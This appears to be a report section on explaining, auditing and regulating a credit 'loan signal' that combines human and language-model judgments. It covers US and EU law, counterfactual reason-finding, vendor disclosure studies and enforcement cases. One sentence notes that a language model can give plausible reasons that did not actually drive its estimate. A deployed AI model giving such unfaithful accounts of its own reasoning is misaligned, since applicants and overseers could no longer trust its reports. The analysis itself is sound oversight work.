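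Another section of the Act, also on GovInfo, covers information from outside sources other than credit bureaus. If such information contributed to the refusal, the applicant has 60 days to ask in writing what kind of information it was, and the lender must tell the applicant about this right when it refuses. The loan signal would probably count as such information unless its supplier is legally a credit bureau, in which case the credit-report duties would apply.

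### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

In Circular 2022-03, issued in 2022, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first released in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) summarised the CFPB's answer on whether lenders with complex models could rely on that checklist as "in many circumstances, no".

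The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, and America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's notice, which describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The circulars were withdrawn, but the rules they interpreted remain in force. Regulation B makes no exception for complex models. An appendix to it, in the copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, covers the main point of the 2023 circular, that a lender can't comply by ticking the closest reason on the form. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Lenders must also comply when they buy the model from someone else. A commentary on JD Supra made this point about the 2022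 circular, and it still holds because Regulation B places the duty on the lender.

Lenders can now dispute how much detail they must give. In 2023 the CFPB said that if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of how they spend their money, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason. Under the surviving commentary, "length of residence" is acceptable without elaboration, so a lender could argue that "purchasing history" is just as specific. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, but judges don't have to follow them. Since the extra detail takes only a few words, a cautious lender should include it.

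### Why a combined signal is hard to explain

"The panel rated you high" means only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It doesn't give applicants a reason, or anything they can correct or dispute.

The CFPB has separate rules on the reasons for refusing credit under credit scoring systems and judgmental systems, and neither fits the loan signal well. In a credit scoring system, the reasons are the factors that the system scored, but the supplier's combining rule works on ten estimates, none of which is a fact about the applicant. In a judgmental system, the reasons are the factors that the person who made the decision reviewed, but no person decided to refuse this applicant, because the lender automatically declines anyone whose signal is 0.18 or above.

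The commentary on mixed systems is more helpful. When a lender uses a scoring stage and a human stage, the reasons for a refusal come from the stage the applicant failed. If a middling score sent the application to a person who then refused it, the reasons come from both stages. The loan signal has no separate stages, but the same logic suggests looking mainly at the language models, because the four underwriters' estimate of 0.05 would have led to an approval.

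The supplier would get better evidence of why the models estimated 0.30 from an experiment than from asking them. A language model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on its estimate, and the lender has to report the factors that did affect it.

### Resetting one fact at a time

The supplier changes one fact in the applicant's file to a typical value, leaves everything else unchanged and has the judges assess the file again. The fall in the signal measures how much that fact counted against the applicant. The supplier then restores the fact and repeats the test with the next one.

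| Fact in the file | Reset to | New signal | Fall | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No change | 0.20 | 0.00 | Decline |
| Irregular income | The same yearly income in equal monthly payments | 0.11 | 0.09 | Approve |
| Four months in current job | Three years | 0.17 | 0.03 | Approve |
| Account opened last month | No recently opened account | 0.19 | 0.01 | Decline |

If the supplier takes a plain average and the underwriters' estimates stay at 0.05, the models' estimates must have fallen from 0.30 to 0.15 when the income became regular.

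The notice should list irregular income first and short time in the current job second. Changing either one would have reversed the refusal. The new account made little difference, so the lender can leave it out without hiding a principal reason. A fact can be a principal reason even if changing it alone wouldn't reverse the decision. For example, if a file has five moderate weaknesses, correcting any one of them may not bring the signal below 0.18, but the lender must still name the most important weaknesses.

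The CFPB accepts two methods for choosing reasons in a scoring system. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average, either among all applicants or among those who only just passed, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. If a scorecard adds up points, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ, then replacing the applicant's points for one factor, sⱼ, with the average, s̄ⱼ, changes the total by the shortfall, s̄ⱼ − sⱼ. Resetting one fact at a time therefore puts the factors in the same order as the CFPB's methods.

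Language models don't assign separate points to each fact, so rerunning them is the nearest equivalent. The lender should choose its comparison group in advance, because the choice can change the order. Four months in a job looks much worse compared with all applicants, many of whom have had the same job for ten years, than compared with those who barely passed.

### When the reasons can mislead

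Some facts matter only in combination. Suppose another applicant has missed payments on two credit cards, and the models treat missed payments on one card as just as bad as missed payments on two. Resetting either card alone leaves the signal at 0.20, but resetting both lowers it to 0.12. Testing one fact at a time would miss the main reason for the refusal. The supplier should therefore reset closely related facts together and test other pairs as well. A file with 12 facts has 66 pairs, which is manageable for software.

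Facts can also overlap. In the original example, suppose that resetting both the income and the job tenure lowers the signal to 0.10. The two separate falls, 0.09 and 0.03, add up to 0.12, but the combined fall is only 0.10. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the combined fall by averaging over the order in which the supplier makes the changes:

- Income accounts for 0.09 if it changes first and 0.07 if it changes second, an average of 0.08.
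- Job tenure accounts for 0.03 if it changes first and 0.01 if it changes second, an average of 0.02.

The order of the reasons stays the same here, but it could change in a file with more overlap. The lender should not use the Shapley value to tell applicants what would have reversed the decision. Subtracting 0.02 from 0.20 gives 0.18, which is still a refusal, but the direct test showed that a longer job tenure would have led to an approval.

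Random variation in the models' answers is a more common problem. Suppose that repeated runs of one unchanged file produce signals with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.028, so even the fall of 0.03 for job tenure could easily be due to chance. Running each version of the file 20 times and comparing the averages reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.006, which is enough to confirm the effect of job tenure but not the fall of 0.01 for the new account.

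The same variation can change the decision itself. If an applicant's signals average 0.20 and vary by this much, about one run in six will fall below 0.18 and lead to an approval, even though nothing in the file has changed. Before refusing anyone close to the threshold, the lender should have the supplier average several runs. Otherwise, chance may be one of the real reasons for the refusal, and the notice would not mention it.

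The human underwriters can't judge the same file 20 times without being influenced by their earlier readings. The supplier can have them record, when they first read the file, which facts they relied on, and then keep their estimates fixed during the test. This will understate the effect of any fact that would have changed their estimates.

The supplier also has to edit every mention of a fact it changes in a file. If it resets the job tenure to three years but leaves in a letter where the applicant mentions starting work in March, the models may react to the contradiction.

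An applicant who is told "irregular income" and responds by sending two years of tax returns is helping the lender to decide correctly. This isn't gaming the signal in Cofone and Strandburg's sense, although some suppliers will object that giving reasons teaches people to game it. The lender should add that the reasons explain only this refusal, and that addressing them doesn't guarantee approval next time, since the supplier may have changed its models by then.

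### Two rulings by the EU's highest court

European law gives people a broader right to an explanation, but they mostly have to ask for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. When an exception applies, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

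In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court was worried that this view would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would have to explain a score it didn't understand, while the bureau that understood the score would owe no explanation.

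The loan signal's supplier would struggle to avoid this ruling, since its lender refuses everyone who scores 0.18 or above. The supplier could argue that the processing isn't solely automated because four people contribute estimates, but none of them can stop a refusal. European data protection authorities expect human involvement to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The court didn't consider a signal that mixes human and AI judgments, so whether one counts as solely automated remains unsettled. The lender's own step is easier to classify as solely automated, because it compares a number with a threshold and nobody reviews the result.

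In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Resetting one fact at a time produces this kind of explanation, so a lender could use the same test for its American and European notices.

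The court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. A national law can't automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake. This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 German ruling that protected SCHUFA's old formula.

SCHUFA has since gone further than the ruling required by publishing the criteria and points for its new score. People can work out how a change such as moving house would affect their score, since one criterion is how long they have lived at their current address. But a lender may combine the score with its own information, so someone who can recalculate their score may still not know why a particular bank refused them, and the bank has to explain that.

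### The new Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must say so and mention the right to a human assessment. The applicant can then give their own view, request a review of the decision and ask for a clear explanation that includes the logic and risks of the automated processing.

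These rights apply when a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if it isn't solely automated, so the supplier's four underwriters would make no difference. The directive is therefore often more useful than the GDPR to a refused applicant. Because it is a directive, lenders have to follow each country's version of it.

The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan. The duties for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law dated 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. Lenders will then have to tell people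 when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the system's user, not its supplier, owes this explanation, even when a human is in the loop.

The starting date of this right is less clear. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes the postponement as covering only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, with other dates unchanged. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which suggests it has applied since August 2026. But the rules defining high-risk systems are in the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that the right doesn't cover any system yet. The dispute may matter little for consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where other EU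 law doesn't already provide the same right.

### What suppliers tell buyers voluntarily

Until a lender negotiates access, it usually has only the supplier's description of the signal. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined how informative such descriptions are for AI systems sold to American state and local governments.

The GovAI Coalition, a network of these governments, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public-sector organisations use the form. The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, using the Center for Democracy & Technology's published criteria for public-sector AI.

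Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another ten named the type of data, such as old permit files from cities, but rarely which cities they came from. The paper gives the number with the lowest score on testing as 22 in one place and 21 in another. These vendors reported no performance results, though most mentioned a way of measuring performance. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data.

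The interviews help explain why. Because the coalition makes completed FactSheets searchable, many vendors treated the form as advertising. When asked about performance, one vendor reported how much time its product saved on writing reports, which may matter to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were right. Vendors also worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. Some agency staff wanted detailed evidence about training data, while a city finance specialist didn't want technical detail and only cared whether the product solved the problem. The coalition mainly checked whether vendors had answered every question, not whether the answers were accurate.

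The scores measure disclosure, so a vendor with a low score may still have a good product. The sample also isn't representative. Completing a FactSheet had become a condition of joining the coalition. Vendors may also disclose more in private negotiations. Kuehnert and colleagues see the FactSheet as a useful start to a conversation. In one case, an agency told a vendor to do the best it could, and the vendor felt safe enough to give an imperfect answer that the two could improve together.

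A lender can get better answers by asking narrower questions and letting the supplier answer in confidence. If it asks "How accurate is the signal?", it may get a reply like the one on another FactSheet, "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Nobody can interpret that number without the data behind it. The lender could instead send a table for the supplier to fill in, because a missing answer is easier to notice in a table than in a vague paragraph. The table could cover the number of loans tested, their dates, the definition of default, and the Brier scores of the signal and of a plain average of the judgments it combines.

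The supplier also depends on the companies behind its six language models. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that such companies can't foresee all the effects of their models on different groups, because those effects depend heavily on how others use the models. They recommend that these companies disclose whom they serve, and that the firms building the models into products test them where people use them. So for the loan signal, a language model company's general fairness results can't replace a test on loan files.

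### What makers of ratings and benchmarks publish

The EU's regulation on sustainability ratings and the international principles for financial benchmarks both deal with numbers that many people rely on but that someone else produces partly by judgment. Loan signals raise a similar problem, although neither the regulation nor the principles cover them.

Since 2 July 2026, the EU regulation has required firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters to publish their methods, models and main assumptions on their websites. If they combine the three areas into one rating, they must disclose the weight of each. They must also say whether they use AI to collect data or produce ratings, and describe its limitations. Paying clients and the rated companies get more detail than the public. Before first issuing a company's rating, a firm must notify the company so that it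 can point out factual errors.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of market regulators, issued its 19 benchmark principles in 2013, after banks had manipulated the interest-rate benchmark LIBOR. Each bank on a panel estimated its own borrowing costs, and LIBOR was the average of the middle half of the estimates. The rule and each bank's estimate were public, but some banks had money at stake in the result and skewed their estimates to move it. Publishing a combining rule doesn't protect anyone from dishonest judges, so an auditor of the loan signal should also ask whether any underwriter earns more when the lender approves more loans.

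| Question | EU sustainability ratings regulation | IOSCO benchmark principles |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, for firms within its scope | Not in themselves, though the EU has binding rules for some benchmarks |
| What does the maker publish about its method? | Methods, models, main assumptions and the weights of the three areas | Enough detail for users to understand the benchmark and judge whether it suits their purpose |
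| What does it publish about judgment? | Its use of AI and the limitations | The rules for using expert judgment and, with each figure, how far it relied on such judgment |
| How does it handle changes? | Publishes changes to its methods | Gives reasons for important changes in advance and lets users comment |

The benchmark principles are the better model for a signal that combines judges, because they cover each result as well as the general method. A rating firm can truthfully publish its weights without revealing that an analyst's opinion decided a particular company's score. The public may also learn little from the weights, since differences in weights accounted for very little of the disagreement between the company ratings that Berg and colleagues reconstructed.

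Neither set of rules focuses on disclosing accuracy against later outcomes. This is understandable for sustainability ratings, because people don't agree on what event would prove one wrong. For loans, default is a clear outcome, so the supplier can publish how many defaults it expected and how many occurred. It can also publish error rates for each group without revealing its rule. New York City already requires employers to publish results by race and sex for some hiring tools. Where a group has few borrowers, the supplier should include the margin of error or combine several years, because differences due to chance could otherwise be mistaken for discrimination.

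Raman and colleagues warn that transparency may not prevent harm if people cannot get mistakes corrected. The public report should therefore explain how an applicant can correct a fact or ask for a review. It should also give the number of refusals that lenders reversed after a review, which could be more informative to readers than the list of weights.

### Who gets what for the loan signal

The applicants' rows in the table set out what the law requires and add that the lender should tell American applicants their signal even if the law doesn't require it. The other rows are recommendations. Auditors, under a confidentiality agreement, see more than anyone in the table.

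| Audience | What they get | When | What the lender or supplier may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant in the US | Irregular income and short time in current job as the reasons; any credit score used, with its key factors; the signal of 0.20 | Within 30 days of a completed application | The combining rule, each judge's estimate and the instructions to the models |
| Refused applicant in the EU | Notice of the refusal and of the automated processing; on request, an explanation of how their data led to the result, and a human review | Notice without delay; an explanation under the GDPR normally within a month of the request | The formula; other trade secrets only as far as an authority or court allows if the applicant disputes it |
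| Lender considering the signal | The kinds of judges; test results with the number and dates of the loans; error rates by group; known weaknesses | Before it signs a contract | The code and exact weights, if an independent reviewer can examine them |
| Lender using the signal | Each judge's estimate; the version of each model and of the rule; the results of resetting facts for every refusal | With each signal, and notice before any change | The code and the instructions to the models, on the same condition |
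| The public | An outline of the method and the role of human judgment; expected and actual defaults; error rates by group; reversed refusals | Once a year, and after any important change | Exact weights, the instructions to the models and anything that could identify an applicant |

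## What enforcement has caught and missed

Regulators, courts and private litigants have examined enough scores and models to show which faults occur in practice, how long they last and who notices them. The table lists seven public cases by date. Most ended in settlements in which the firm admitted nothing. "Alleged" marks claims that no court or agency has found to be true. The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets.

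| Case | Authority and date | What was wrong | How it came to light | How long it lasted | Payment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | SEC, 2011 | A coding error disabled a risk control, and managers hid it | An employee found it while testing a new version | April 2007 to autumn 2009 | $217m to clients; $25m penalty | Independent consultant; lifetime industry ban for the co-founder |
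| JPMorgan | US and UK regulators, 2013 | A new model roughly halved the reported risk | Journalists reported the trades, and the bank then reviewed the model | January to May 2012 | About $1.02bn in penalties | Return to the old model; orders to improve controls |
| Apple Card | New York State, 2021 | No violation found; poor explanations | Customers complained on Twitter | Applications from August to November 2019 | None | Faster appeals and clearer explanations |
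| Meta | Justice Department, 2022 | Alleged: software skewed housing ads by race and sex | Journalists, civil rights groups and researchers tested the ads | Several years | Just over $115,000 | New system, numerical targets and outside reviewer |
| SafeRent | Federal court, private lawsuit, 2024 | Alleged: tenant scores ignored housing vouchers and harmed Black and Hispanic applicants | Rejected applicants sued | Claims went back to May 2020 | $2.275m | Five years of limits on scoring voucher holders |
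| Two Sigma | SEC, January 2025 | The firm left known weaknesses open, and an employee changed models without permission | Staff knew of the weaknesses; the firm uncovered the changes | March 2019 to August 2023 | $165m to clients; $90m penalty | Order to stop the violations |
| Earnest | Massachusetts, July 2025 | Alleged: a variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, and refusal notices gave wrong reasons | State investigation | The variable until 2017; an immigration rule until 2023 | $2.5m | Yearly tests, records and reports to the state |

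### Hidden faults in investment models

AXA Rosenberg used a three-part model to manage money for institutions. One part rated companies on their earnings and valuation, and another estimated risks. The third, the Optimizer, acted as the combining rule, balancing their results to recommend a portfolio. The SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) traces an error in the model to April 2007, when two programmers connected a new risk model to the Optimizer. Nobody independent checked their code. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code didn't convert them to the same scale, so the Optimizer gave almost no weight to risks that many companies share, such as those of a whole industry.

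The same mistake would be easy to make in the loan example. Suppose the six language models send 0.30, but the combining software reads this as 0.30%, or 0.003. The plain average drops from 0.20 to 0.022, and the lender approves the loan. An auditor who reviewed the judges one by one would find nothing wrong, because each did its work correctly. The unanimity test would expose the error, because setting all ten judges to 0.10 would produce a signal of 0.041 instead of 0.10.

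AXA Rosenberg's simulations before launch did not reveal the error. An employee noticed it in June 2009 while comparing the next version of the risk model with the current one, and urged the firm to fix it immediately. A senior official told staff to keep quiet about it and not fix it. Meanwhile, clients were complaining that their portfolios were too exposed to particular industries, and the firm blamed market volatility. The disabled part of the model should have helped prevent that exposure.

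In September a committee approved the correction, although some of its members didn't know they were correcting an error. The chief executive learned of the error only in November. The firm disclosed it to the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived for an inspection, and told clients two weeks later. The error had affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million.

The firm had suitable controls on paper. Its policy required staff to tell top management about any control failure that cost $25,000 or more, and this one cost over $200 million. The firm also told clients that its internal controls covered the unit that built the model, but its internal audit programme didn't cover that unit. Only a small group led by the senior official had full access to the code, and none of its members worked in compliance. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that a supplier's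 controls work in practice, such as the last three errors staff reported and what happened next.

The firm repaid the clients' losses and paid a $25 million penalty. Its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, according to the SEC (2011). The firm also agreed to hire an independent consultant with expertise in quantitative investing, according to NYU School of Law. That expertise matters because a general compliance consultant might not have found a scaling error.

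JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss also involved a small arithmetical mistake. The bank's chief investment office had taken very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank measured this risk by value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss it should rarely exceed. In late January 2012, while the office was over its limit, it switched to a new model that cut the estimate by about half. In April the bank reported that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it returned to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million.

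The bank's inquiry later found that staff had run the new model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates when its designer had meant to divide by their average, which probably halved the volatility that the model measured. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model after only limited tests against past results. The model made the office appear to be within its limit while the positions grew, though it didn't cause the trades, which lost about $6.2 billion.

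Journalists drew attention to the trades in April by reporting on a trader whom competitors called the London Whale. A US Senate inquiry found that the OCC, the bank's main federal supervisor, had received reports that the bank had broken the limit and that a new model would lower the figure, but hadn't followed up. SR 11-7, issued the year before, included a call for independent validation. The guidance was sound, but neither the bank nor the OCC applied it firmly enough when the new model produced a convenient result.

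The SEC found that employees at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, had recognised weaknesses in some of its investment models by March 2019, including that too many people could change the models' settings. The firm didn't address these weaknesses until August 2023. From November 2021, one modeller changed settings in more than a dozen models without permission. Those settings controlled how far a model's forecasts had to differ from those of the firm's other models, and so how much each model added to the others. Some funds gained from the changes and others lost, so a check of the firm's average results could have missed them. A monthly rerun of old cases would have been more likely to detect them.

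Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings. Prosecutors separately indicted the modeller, Jian Wu, for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) recounts the accusation that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm uncovered his scheme. The charges are unproven, but a simple control failed regardless. Nobody should be able to change a live model alone, least of all someone whose pay depends on its results.

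### Scores that affect borrowers and tenants

Earnest, a student lender, combined a scoring model with human judgment. Its early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, and people chose the variables and weights they expected to predict default. One variable was the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, alleges that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. Earnest stopped using the variable in September 2017 and denies all the allegations.

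The state also objected to how people used the model. Until 2018, underwriters could override its recommendations on approval and price, despite a written policy that required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions. Earnest had no written rules for making these exceptions and no practice of recording them. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. Earnest allegedly designed a later model, at least in part, to reproduce those decisions. If so, the effects of the underwriters' discretion would have persisted even without it, because the model would have learned from their decisions.

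Some of Earnest's refusal notices allegedly gave the wrong reason because employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that, at various times, omitted educational variables the scoring model used. When the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a second model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes produced none. An employee who couldn't see why the scoring model had declined the applicant then had to infer the reason.

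Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) summarises the result, but the detailed terms are more useful to an auditor. Earnest must keep the following for each application:

- the information the model used and its prediction
- how the lender used that prediction, the decision and any price offered
- the borrower's later repayment record, if the applicant took the loan

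These records would allow most of the outcomes analysis needed for the loan signal. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models, test them for discrimination every year and use methods that ensure its underwriting models are interpretable. It may hire an outside reviewer but doesn't have to. The attorney general can request raw data, which is a useful safeguard when a company reviews itself. Earnest has up to 180 days for its first review, 90 more for corrections and 60 more for its report. The state could therefore wait about eleven months for that report, and three annual reports follow it.

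In the SafeRent case, the alleged fault was a missing input. SafeRent sells landlords a score for rental applicants. The plaintiffs, a community organisation and two Black women with housing vouchers, said the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, but ignored the vouchers. Public housing authorities pay landlords directly for, on average, over 73% of a voucher holder's rent, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page on the case by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Cohen Milstein. An applicant with old credit-card debts might therefore look risky even though most of the rent was secure. Landlords couldn't adjust the score to correct this.

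SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to it because it wasn't a landlord. In July 2023 the court let the case proceed because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the score had a disparate impact and that landlords relied solely on it. The case settled before any court decided whether those allegations were true. The loan signal's supplier could face a similar argument if the signal affects home-improvement loans, since the lender also follows the signal without review.

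The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) specifies that the settlement isn't an admission of fault and lets the court enforce it for five years after SafeRent confirms the changes. In ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, SafeRent said it still believed its scores complied with the law. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reported that the settlement requires landlords who want a score to certify that the applicant doesn't currently have a publicly funded voucher. This requirement protects voucher holders but not other tenants whom the score may misjudge, and it doesn't make SafeRent reveal or repair its formula.

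The Apple Card inquiry shows that a suspicious result can have an innocent explanation. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder reported a similar gap. The New York State Department of Financial Services then used regression to analyse the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

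Spouses who share their finances can still have different credit records, for example if only one is named on the mortgage, or if one has several credit cards and the other has one. The bank could identify lawful factors behind every decision people had complained about to the department. Its customer service staff hadn't been able to do this for the entrepreneur, and it had made customers wait six months to appeal. US law didn't require the bank to explain its decision, because it had granted credit, though less than the customer expected.

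The department's finding doesn't establish that the card treats women fairly, because comparing people with equivalent credit records can't show whether using those records is itself fair. The department added that unequal access to credit was still a systemic problem. But the inquiry is a good example of how to answer a complaint about a secret rule, because the investigators obtained the decisions themselves instead of arguing about a few striking cases.

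### Numerical targets for Meta's housing ads

Unlike the other firms, Meta agreed to a measurable limit on the difference between groups. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page summarises the government's allegation that Meta's software used protected characteristics when choosing who saw housing ads. Meta paid a penalty of just over $115,000, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads*. The more important term required a new system to bring each ad's audience closer to the set of people eligible to see it.

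Meta measures the gap by adding up the absolute differences between each group's expected and actual shares of an ad's showings, then dividing by two. If men and women should each get 50% of the showings but women get 60%, the gap is (0.10 + 0.10)/2, or 10%. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* set the targets for the end of 2023. Meta had to keep the gap at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026.

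The settlement also required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented, according to Guidehouse's report. Meta also paid the firm. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that the reviewer worked from totals Meta supplied every four months. It had no privileged access to internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs. It could check Meta's calculations but had little way to check the counts behind them. Guidehouse describes its work a little more broadly, saying it also assessed how Meta sampled the audience and estimated race.

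Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran the same ads in pairs, with and without Meta's correction, and found that the correction reduced the gap. It also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. Their alternative, which divides an ad's budget between groups, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. The extra cost therefore came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

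They also criticised the targets for counting showings, because Meta could close a gap by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few men. The targets also give every ad equal weight, however often it is shown. Suppose Meta runs 92 ads with 1,000 showings each and 8 ads with a million each. If only the 92 smaller ads are within the limit, Meta meets the 91.7% target even though almost 99% of showings come from ads that exceed it.

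Meta could also close a gap by reaching fewer people in the group that was doing better, and a lender with a target for approval rates could do the same. In the earlier example, the lender approved 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Cutting white approvals to 52.5% would raise the ratio to 0.80 without approving any more Black applicants. A settlement or contract that sets a numerical target should therefore also limit how far total approvals may fall.

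### Lawsuits over hidden applicant scores

Two lawsuits against makers of hiring software concern signals that most applicants never see. In one of them, *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal court in California let him pursue the claim that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do and maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions. The case could involve a very large number of applicants, since Workday reported in its filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period.

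Job applicants sued Eightfold in California in January 2026 over secrecy rather than discrimination. They argue that its match scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so they should have been told about the scores and been able to correct mistakes. Eightfold disputes the claims. If the applicants are right, a supplier could break the law by hiding a score from the person it describes, even if the score is accurate. The Workday plaintiffs have a harder task because they need evidence of how the tools affected different groups, and Workday and its customers hold most of it.

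### New York City's audit-and-publish law

New York City has tried to produce such evidence without a lawsuit. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 for each later violation.

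*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may use no such software, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgment. An employer can decide that its tool falls outside this definition without telling anyone. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law.

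The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also tested the city's helpline, and three quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached the right department. The city generally agreed with the report's recommendations, which included handling complaints better and looking for violations more actively.

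Two complaints in two years are weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants who don't know that software scored them have no reason to complain. The law relies on those applicants to spot a missing notice. It also gives an employer with an unfavorable audit a reason to conclude that its tool isn't covered. A stronger law would require every employer that uses scoring software, including those that consider themselves exempt, to file a short statement with the city so that officials would have a list to check.

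### Who found the faults

The table contains six cases of proven or alleged faults, plus Apple Card, where investigators found no violation. Insiders noticed the faults at AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma. Journalists brought two more cases to light, along with researchers and civil rights groups in Meta's case. A lawsuit exposed the alleged fault at SafeRent, and a state investigation exposed those at Earnest. Routine examinations didn't uncover any of the six first, although AXA Rosenberg was expecting one when it confessed.

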